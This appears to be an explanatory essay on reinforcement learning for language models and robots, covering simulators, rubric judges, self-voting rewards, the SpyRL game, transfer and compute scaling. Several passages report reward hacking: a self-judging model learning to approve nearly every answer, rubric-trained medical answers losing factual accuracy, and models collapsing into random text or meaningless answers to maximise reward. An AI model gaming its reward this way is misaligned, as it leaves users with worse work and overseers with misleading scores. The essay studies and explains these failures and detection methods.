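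The network learned in simulation, where at each step it received a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the plasma matched the researchers' targets for shape, position and current, and a large penalty if it broke an operating limit. The network then controlled the real machine without further training. In a test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's boundary, against a goal of 2, and 0.62 kiloamperes in its current, against a goal of 5. In another experiment, the network kept two separate plasmas in the machine for 200 milliseconds.

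The simulator left out some of the physics, including how heating changes the pressure and current inside the plasma. The researchers represented these effects with a few adjustable numbers. For each simulated attempt, they drew new values from the ranges seen in past experiments and hid them from the policy, so it had to work across those ranges. They also simulated the delays and noise of the real sensors.

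The real power supplies could get stuck at zero output when the current in a coil changed direction, so the researchers penalised currents near zero. The policy learned to raise the voltage and get through the change quickly.

A policy's search for easy ways to score is useful when the simulator is accurate. When the researchers specified only a steady position and current, the policy made the plasma less elongated, which removed a troublesome instability.

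The simulator could be rough partly because the policy constantly corrected itself. In one experiment, any vertical drift of the plasma tended to grow at a rate of 1,400 per second, but it grew by only about 15% in the tenth of a millisecond between commands. The blog post *Reinforcement learning, deterministic chaos, and scaling simulation* argues that systems trained on faulty simulations will eventually fail completely in the real world. Simulation errors are a serious problem for anyone who has to plan far ahead. If errors in a forecast double every day, extending the forecast by ten days takes starting measurements about 1,000 times more accurate. A policy that can measure and correct every few moments doesn't need such a long forecast.

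Rapid correction also suits racing drones. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former human world champions in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The hand, the tokamak and the drone also had the advantages of well-understood physics, exact goals and attempts that lasted minutes at most.

### Simulators learned from data

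When the physics is too complicated to write down, a neural network can learn to predict it from past experiments, much as MuZero learned to predict games. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim et al., 2024) trained a network on records from an American tokamak to estimate the chance of one kind of instability, then used this network as the practice environment for a controller. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau et al., 2025) took a similar approach to safely shutting down the plasma in the Swiss tokamak, using data from a few hundred earlier experiments.

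These *learned world models* are most reliable near their data, but reinforcement learning rewards an agent for leaving that region whenever the model wrongly predicts a high reward outside it. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) describes a hope for a general simulator in which robots could safely practise extreme trial and error, then act in reality without more training. The fusion results support only a much narrower version of this.

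### Websites, tools and imitation customers

Software is easier to simulate than a robot because a sandbox can run the real program. The simulation differs from the real world in what surrounds the program, such as other users, outside services and live data. Builders have to decide which parts to reproduce fully and which to replace with a crude stand-in, according to Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with two people from the company Prime Intellect. For example, if a copy of a booking site accepts every credit card, a model trained on it will never learn what to do when a payment fails.

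A cheaper option is to have a language model predict what the website or database would do next. But the model may report three items in stock and then accept an order for five. A policy could also learn to repeat a refused request until the simulated database accepts it, which would be useless with a real one.

Language models can also simulate customers. But if the simulated customer always states the problem clearly and never loses patience, the policy won't be trained to handle people who are unclear or impatient. Even in the card game Hanabi, which is far simpler than customer service, Hu and colleagues' best program did much worse with people than with other programs.

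### SPADE: a model that builds its own practice worlds

SPADE (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments), published in August 2026, combines simulation with problems the model sets for itself. Liu and colleagues train one language model both to design environments and to act in them. Each environment is a Python program that keeps track of what has happened, so it can't contradict itself about details such as what is in stock, as a language model simulating the environment can.

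A simple environment might be a game of guessing a five-letter word in six tries, with feedback after each guess. Others imitate office software. For these, the designer writes tools, a database they can change, and three to five instructions that the solver receives one at a time. The solver earns the reward only if it completes every instruction.

For each environment, the designer also writes a hint, which may give a strategy but not the answer. The solver makes 16 attempts with the hint and 16 without it, and the designer's reward depends partly on the difference between the two average scores, called *hint-based regret*. The first two rows here are invented, and the third comes from one of SPADE's audio tasks.

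| Environment | Score without hint | Score with hint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio task | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Regret rewards problems that are slightly out of reach and gives nothing for impossible ones, but it makes up only 40% of the reward. The other 60% is a more familiar reward for environments that the solver wins about half the time. For the two smaller models, hints were often misleading and the difference was below zero for long stretches, although these models still improved.

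Software checks that each environment runs. For the imitation office tools, it also tests every success condition from several starting points, and a language model judges whether the tools can meet each condition. These checks help remove broken tasks but don't compare the environments with real software. Yang and colleagues point out that a generated environment is useful only if it preserves the dynamics and consequences of the activity it represents.

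After SPADE's game training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 53.0 when trained on the 400 hand-built environments of Zeng and colleagues. SPADE's gains were largest on generated puzzles, at up to 18 points, and were about one point on competition mathematics. In an ablation without outside documents, the best average was 53.5, and the designer at one stage produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues chose the best training stage for each ablation run by its score on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates those results.

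The office-tool training gives a better idea of how far such practice transfers:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACEBench-Agent | 62.0 | 75.9 | 13.9 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn | 49.0 | 54.7 | 5.7 |
| τ²-bench | 49.0 | 52.6 | 3.6 |

Liu and colleagues observe that the gain depended on how closely the benchmark resembled the generated environments. All three benchmarks use simulated tools, so performance transfers less well even between simulations when they differ. In τ²-bench a language model plays the customer, so the results don't measure how the trained model would do with real customers.

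Liu and colleagues also prove that if both roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the solver is as good as its training allows in every valid environment. The proof assumes that hints always raise the solver to its best possible performance, which the smaller models' results contradict. It also covers only environments in the designer's repertoire, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer can't write anything more complex than its underlying model can express.

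### Activities that nobody can simulate well

Scientists can simulate how one molecule fits another, but whether a drug helps a patient depends on a huge number of interactions in the body. Many of these interactions have not been measured, and a simulator can't include a side effect whose cause is unknown.

A program can practise trading on recorded prices from financial markets, but those prices don't react to its trades. Suppose it buys a million shares at a recorded price of $100 and sells them at $102, for an apparent profit of $2 million. In a real market, if its buying had raised the average price it paid to $103, it would have lost $1 million. Other traders may also change their behaviour once they notice the strategy.

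Organisations are even harder to simulate, because the outcome of a decision depends on the reactions of many people. A company that reorganises its sales department does so once, in conditions that never quite recur, so there is little data for calibrating a simulator. It may also take years to find out whether the reorganisation worked.

### Learning from slow experiments

When no simulator is good enough, robots can run real experiments instead. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried about 350 recipes in 17 days and reported making 41 of its 58 target compounds. At that rate it would need roughly 700 years to make as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training. Other chemists disputed the result, arguing that the analysis had misidentified products and that none of the materials was new. Real experiments avoid the errors of a simulator, but they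 still need a reliable way to identify what was made.

A model therefore has to learn as much as possible from each slow experiment. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that animals learn far more from their surroundings than just the reward at the end of an episode, because they learn to predict what they observe. A model could do the same in a laboratory, where an X-ray measurement of a failed sample contains thousands of numbers. By training to predict them, the model could learn a lot from an experiment even if the reward was zero. It could then simulate the next round of experiments, so that the laboratory tests only the most promising recipes. Wang and colleagues take a similar approach to fusion, where each experiment is too valuable to use for random exploration.

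### The big world argument

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think simulations will never be enough. Their *big world hypothesis* is that in many problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Any model of the world that fits inside the agent must therefore leave things out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) had made a similar point about an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) develops the hypothesis formally.

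According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the core of Javed and Sutton's argument is that the world grows more complex as computing power increases, so faster computers may not solve the problem. A bank with faster computers can simulate last year's market in more detail, but its rivals also have faster computers, and their programs are now part of the market.

Sutton is particularly doubtful about simulating people. "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data*. He also objects that somebody has to decide what data to generate, which brings human judgment back in. SPADE partly supports this objection, because its researchers chose the six skills that the games exercise and the documents that inspire the games.

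One reply is that a simulation can itself be a big world. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes a row of black and white cells in which a simple rule, Rule 110, sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation. An agent that sees only part of the row has to keep learning, because cells outside its view keep influencing the ones it sees. This shows that a tiny program can endlessly give an agent new things to learn, but nothing it learned there would help it with a real-world task such as dealing with a customer.

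The best reply to Sutton and Javed's argument is that a simulator only has to be accurate about the things that affect the goal, for as long as the policy takes to measure and correct its mistakes. The plasma simulator left out important physics and still produced a controller that worked the first time. Their argument rules out simulation for an activity only if the parts left out matter and are too unpredictable to cover by randomly varying the simulation. This is plausible for markets and organisations, but much less so for a machine in a laboratory or a program in a sandbox.

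Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed's alternative is an agent that never stops learning from its own experience. In a talk described in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, Javed argued that methods that work well in very large networks can fail when the world is much bigger than the agent, and that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are more promising. But today's neural networks often overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, as The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* explains. Sutton considers this "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning, which they expect to take five to ten years.

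## Can the method reach work that no program can check?

An essay, a business strategy or a letter to a client has no answer key. Several versions can be good, and one version can succeed in some respects and fail in others (*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, 2026). Reinforcement learning still needs a reward for every rollout, so developers can replace the verifier with a less exact way of scoring, or train on checkable tasks and hope that the skill carries over.

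Researchers have tried several replacements for checking by program, and most of them raise scores at first. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence, so how reliable each replacement is depends largely on where it gets its evidence.

### Checklists marked by a model

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted by importance. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". The rubric's criteria are that there are three bullet points, that each is about Paris and that the word is absent. An answer that meets two of them earns 2/3.

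Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on about 56,000 prompts of this kind. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists in advance, and one of two open OpenAI models judged the answers. A program could also check every requirement, so the researchers could measure the judges' mistakes exactly.

| Source of the reward | Score on IF-Eval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Checklist, judge with 20 billion parameters | 84.2 |
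| Checklist, judge with 120 billion parameters | 85.0 |
| Exact rules | 88.9 |

The checklists produced about 70% of the gain from exact rules, although the judges were often wrong. On the untrained model's answers, the judges passed 28–29% of the requirements that an answer had not met and rejected 13–14% of those it had met.

Training can still work with this many errors if they are random. The smaller judge gives credit for 87% of the requirements an answer meets and 28% of those it misses. An answer that meets all three Paris requirements therefore earns 0.87 on average, and one that meets two earns 0.68. Many individual marks are wrong, but over thousands of attempts the better answers earn more. Marking each requirement separately also averages out some of the errors. With the smaller judge, a single verdict on the whole answer led to a score of 80.8, 3.4 points lower than the checklist.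 The larger judge did slightly better with a single verdict (85.6).

The judge also has to be better than the model it is training. When a fixed copy of the untrained model marked the answers, the score did not improve. When the model marked its own answers using the weights being trained, its score fell to 55.1 within 400 steps. Training can then raise the reward by making the marking more lenient, and the drop is consistent with a model that has learned to approve nearly every answer. Adding examples with known marks and a penalty for lenience prevented the collapse, but the best score was only 77.0.

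These prompts mostly concern form, such as length, layout and forbidden words. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that more subjective work may not break down into pass-or-fail items.

### Answers that meet the rubric and get worse

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

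The noise in a judge's scores averages out over many attempts, but the bias does not. If a judge gives higher scores to long answers, flattery or answers that claim to have met the criteria, training will push the model towards such answers, just as it pushes a simulated robot to exploit its simulator's errors.

Even an accurate judge can't reward what the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions and had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

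The rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including specific content. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 90.2% of their weight was on criteria of this kind, such as stating that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The model learned to write longer answers that made more claims. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The rubric score improved steadily, so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed these declines. Models rather than doctors gave the seven-point scores, so they are not a final measure of medical quality, but a drop in factual correctness would matter a great deal to a patient.

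*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this problem every 20 training steps by having a stronger judge from a different family of models mark the same answers as the training judge. If the stronger judge's marks fall while the training judge's marks rise, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A fixed bias in either judge couldn't cause this, because it would shift all that judge's marks by the same amount. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both judges make. The method also tries to prevent exploitation by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains against the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training.

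### Agreement among the model's own answers

Another approach, which R-Zero used in self-play, needs no judge. It rewards an answer for matching the model's other answers to the same question. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are split evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer will nearly always be the most common.

As in self-play, the reward is misleading when the model tends to make one particular mistake. Suppose the right answer is 12, the model makes 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward is the share of attempts that gave the same answer. The last column shows what the advantage would be if an answer key set the reward.

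| Answers given | Attempts | Reward for each | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 15 | 16 | 16/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Most say 15 | 15 | 15/16 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| One says 12 | 1 | 1/16 | −3.87 | +3.87 |

Sixteen matching wrong answers earn the maximum reward. When one attempt is right, the model gets exactly the opposite of the correct lesson.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested a stricter version, which gives a reward of 1 for the most common of 32 answers and 0 for any other. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions that were not in the training data. With each training set, the model's best score was about twice its score before training. With two of the sets, it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

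On the third and hardest set, the model's accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while its reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This strategy earns the highest possible reward when the reward depends only on agreement, so a model is more likely to find it the longer it trains. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when training continued long enough.

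Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- stopping at the right moment, which took a set of problems with known answers, though 1% of the training set was enough;
- training only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could pick out by how often the model's answers agreed;
- taking the votes once, from the pretrained model, and keeping them fixed.

Fixed votes worked about as well as votes that the model updated as it learned. Most of the benefit therefore came from sharpening what the pretrained model could already work out by voting. Some of the gain may not have depended on the votes being right, since the same model also improved on MATH-500 with random rewards.

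Voting among a model's answers doesn't help much with essays, because essays don't end in a single value that can be compared. Its successes, including those that *SeRL* reports for problems a model writes itself, come from reasoning tasks, and Dash and colleagues see no evidence yet that it extends to open-ended work. Some other methods can handle longer answers but still need a reference answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a model to compare a free-form answer with the reference, and *RLPR* (2025) bases the reward on the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference.

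### Turning part of the task into a game

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, look for something checkable inside an open-ended task. Their method, SpyRL, borrows from the party game Who Is the Spy? To train a model to summarise, it runs five copies of the model as players:

1. Four players receive a complete government report. The fifth, the spy, receives the report with 20% of the text hidden.
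2. All five write a summary.
3. Each player reads the summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
4. Players earn a reward as voters for identifying the spy, and a separate reward as writers for attracting few votes.

Suppose the spy gets three votes, player A gets two and the others get none. The four ordinary players average 0.5 votes, 2.5 fewer than the spy. If both weights in the reward formula are 1, the spy loses 2.5 points and the four ordinary players share them equally, gaining 0.625 each. Player A then loses 1.5 points for getting more votes than the ordinary players' average, and the other three gain 0.5 each for getting fewer.

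| Player | Votes | Reward as writer |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −2.5 |
| A | 2 | 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875 |
| B, C and D | 0 each | 0.625 + 0.5 = +1.125 |

The rewards add up to zero, as in the games where self-play works best. Only the voters' reward is verifiable, because the program knows who the spy is, although Wang and colleagues describe the writers' reward as verifiable too. The writers' reward depends on the opinions of other copies of the model. SpyRL therefore trains a judge on a question with a known answer, then uses that judge on a question without one. This works only if the summaries that look like the spy's are also the worse summaries.

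The evidence for that is fairly good. In 100 games each of summarising and story writing, players who received more votes tended to get lower quality rankings from GPT-4o. Ten doctoral students also ranked anonymous stories written for 400 prompts. They preferred stories from Qwen3-4B trained with SpyRL to those from the original model in 80% of cases on one benchmark and 85% on the other. Evidence from human judges is rare, though only one student judged each prompt.

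Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with rubric training in which GPT-4o was the judge. GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's stories 48–49% of the time, close to a tie. The comparison probably favours the rubric model, because GPT-4o judged both its training and the test. SpyRL needed no outside judge, while the GPT-4o marking cost about $900.

A model can also find loopholes in this kind of game. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained one model to write claims that a document doesn't support and another to detect them. The program labelled every claim from the first model as unsupported. The first model then learned to earn a high reward by writing true claims, which the detector rightly didn't flag. After the researchers added checks for this, the model began producing refusals and meaningless answers, and they had to penalise those as well.

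### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

Instead of replacing the verifier, researchers can train a model on mathematics and test it on other tasks. The results so far conflict. *Tulu 3* (2024) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved school mathematics without harming other abilities, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero became worse than its pretrained model at following formatting instructions.

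In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and another imitated a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on three groups of four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
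|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and false claims | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.) Reinforcement learning improved all three groups, while imitation made the last one much worse. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods when they tested more than 20 existing models, although most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas.

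The transfer score is the average relative gain in another group of benchmarks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. Reinforcement learning scores 29.3% for the last group in the table. Most of this comes from CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the score is 4.6%. The low starting accuracy on CoQA suggests that the pretrained model had trouble with the test's format, which training may have fixed. On IF-Eval, the gain was only 0.8 points.

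All 12 benchmarks also have answers that a program can check. The experiment shows that skill can transfer from one checkable subject to others, as it did from simple games to mathematics in SPIRAL, but not that training a model on mathematics makes it write better essays.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing that. They had GPT-4o compare stories and summaries by the untrained Qwen3-4B with those by the version that had played the spy game with mathematics texts. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's stories 40.9% of the time and its summaries 42–46% of the time, so this training seems to have made the model worse at writing. The result may not hold more widely, because the judge was a model and the training differed from ordinary RLVR.

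Transfer between kinds of writing was better. The model trained on summaries won 59.1% of the story comparisons. The model trained on stories won 52–56% of the summary comparisons, which is weaker evidence because the untrained model won 51–52% in a similar test against itself.

### The olympiad results

The strongest claims for general methods came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2025, each announced that a language model had scored 35 of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people marked them. Alexander Wei of OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while the model worked on the problems, rather than a method built for mathematics. He also said that long proofs had required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind said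 its model had more specialised help, including a collection of good solutions and general hints about olympiad problems.

Neither company published enough about its training for outsiders to test how general its method was. Even a general method may not produce skills that transfer from one kind of work to another. OpenAI might be able to use the same algorithm to train a model on business strategy, but it would still need a reward for good strategies. Proofs are a favourable case because expert markers usually agree on whether a proof is correct, so a developer can measure how often a model judge is wrong. Experts disagree much more about strategies, and a judge trained on their opinions would learn those disagreements.

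## Would more computing power be enough?

OpenAI attributed its olympiad result partly to more computation, so developers might overcome some of these difficulties by using more of it for the same kind of training. Researchers have begun to measure how much each extra GPU-hour of reinforcement learning improves accuracy, but nearly all the measurements come from mathematics.

### The S-shaped curve

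Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RLVR, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems held back from the training collection and recorded the share of correct answers. One formula fitted the results well:

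R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the accuracy after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting accuracy. A is the *ceiling*, the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the *midpoint*, the number of GPU-hours needed for half the total gain, and B is the *steepness* of the curve. On a graph whose horizontal axis goes up by factors of ten, the curve looks like a stretched S.

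Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on newer chips and a model more than 80 times smaller. It had a fitted ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.7. Those values give the following:

| GPU-hours | Share of the total possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
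| 200,000 | 99% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run followed their forecast closely. Such a forecast can help a developer decide whether to continue an expensive run. The test was easier than it sounds, though, because by their formula only 7% of the gain was left to forecast.

### What a fitted ceiling proves

The formula describes one model learning from one set of problems with one set of methods. Most of the changes that Khatri and colleagues made to their methods affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling and left the ceiling about where it was. Longer answers, larger training batches and a larger model raised it:

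| Training run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger training batches | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the first three differ only modestly, but the midpoints differ much more. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 79% of its total gain and the large-batch run only 21%, so a developer comparing them then could easily choose the one with the lower ceiling. Llama 4 Scout exceeded the smaller model's best accuracy with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

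Some ceilings are engineering faults. One early version of the recipe had a ceiling of 0.52 because the programs that wrote the answers and the ones that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. The researchers raised the ceiling to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer.

The predicted ceiling also depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a *power law*, which researchers normally use for pretraining, to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, which means the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, which turned out to be right.

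A short training run may not show which formula will predict the results of a longer one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. Over the first 200 steps, an S-curve fitted the scores about as well as a *log-linear* formula, in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points, without a ceiling. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing, the mathematics-only model's scores stayed close to the log-linear forecast, while the other model's flattened out like the S-curve. Both formulas were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

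A fitted ceiling is therefore good evidence about a run that has already started to flatten, as long as the developer changes nothing else. Bailey and colleagues' estimate that their Lean system would eventually prove 67.1% of its targets has the same limits. Khatri and colleagues' curves also measure success in a single attempt, so they can't show whether the extra training sharpened existing abilities or added new ones.

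### Ord's estimate

Leading developers rarely publish curves with numbers on them, so Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, read the slopes off charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models. On AIME, o1's accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computing power to answer each question. When OpenAI used 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose only from about 33% to 66%.

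Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in computing power as thinking does for the same gain, so matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more training. Rounding makes his case look stronger. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in training, the 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more training. A later OpenAI chart, in which accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, implies about 7,400 times more.

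He then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimated that 100 times more training is equivalent to about 1,000 times more computing per answer. Doubling the number of tenfold increases again, from three to six, gives about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning for one GPT-sized step. This estimate combines two rough conversion rates, and an error in either one has a huge effect on the result.

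Developers could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of the total bill. The table shows what each further tenfold increase does to the whole cost of training:

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a multiple of pretraining | Total compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
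| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the row with equal amounts in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind, and that one or two more increases might be affordable. A million-fold increase from Grok 4's level would take about five years of the world's electricity. He expects later gains to come mainly from models that think for longer, which costs money every time somebody uses them.

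### How solid is the figure of 10,000?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this analysis but recommends taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". OpenAI had removed the scale from its chart, and the slopes come from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with their best recipe as with GRPO, although these experiments used far less computing power than OpenAI's.

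This objection is more damaging than a factor of two suggests, because doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in computing power needed. A 10,000-fold increase becomes 100-fold, and a 1,000,000-fold increase becomes 1,000-fold. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was cheap, and Epoch AI thinks that better and more varied tasks have probably raised the returns since then.

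Thinking for longer also cannot fully replace training. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some long tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking, so there is no meaningful exchange rate between thinking and training for those tasks. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, partly because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones.

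The gains from more computing power depend on how fast it grows as well as how much each increase helps. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* forecast that reinforcement learning compute, then growing tenfold every few months, would catch up with total training compute within about a year and slow to the general growth rate of about four times a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about five years and a million-fold increase about ten, if companies can sustain the growth. The article also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems first.

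### Pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Developers also have to decide how to divide a budget between the two kinds of training. Testing many divisions with large language models is too expensive, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used small models that play chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned the reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

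With small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the computing power for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. A company that wants more from reinforcement learning may therefore need to do more pretraining as well.

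Those gains were in pass@1. Pass@16 hardly changed in the larger chess models and sometimes fell, and further pretraining often raised it more than reinforcement learning did. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

Cheng and colleagues found similarly mixed results in language models. Pass@1024 usually fell on mathematics, as other researchers had found. But on BoxNet, a generated puzzle that the pretrained Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

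They also used a language model to sort answers by method, taking 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question (an average of 2.66, against 3.24 for the pretrained model), but 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the pretrained model's 16. In one programming question, all 16 of the pretrained model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster. This is weak evidence that the trained model invented methods, because a method the pretrained model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, and binary search is a standard textbook method.

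Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Both pass@1 and pass@16 rose log-linearly on the training tasks as reinforcement learning continued, and accuracy also rose on unseen tasks. Meta concluded that its training made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning. However, Meta measured training in steps and gave no computing figures, so the slope can't be compared with Ord's. Sixteen attempts are also too few to rule out sharpening.

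### Silver and Sutton: experience will overtake human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience, which will eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems (summarised in The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*). The agents would learn continuously for months or years and use an internal model of the world to predict the results of their actions.

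Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world instead of human opinions of an answer. For example, an agent helping someone get fitter might learn from their heart rate, sleep and step count. Such measurements avoid the biases of human judges, but they arrive slowly, have many causes besides the agent's advice and are only indirect measures of health.

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, and his stated aim is a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). The company raised $1.1 billion in 2026 to train agents in simulations, and investors value it at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Its newly named cofounders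 include Wojciech Czarnecki, the first author of the spinning-top study of games. Google will supply the large amount of computing power the plan needs, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). The company does not appear to have published any experimental results.

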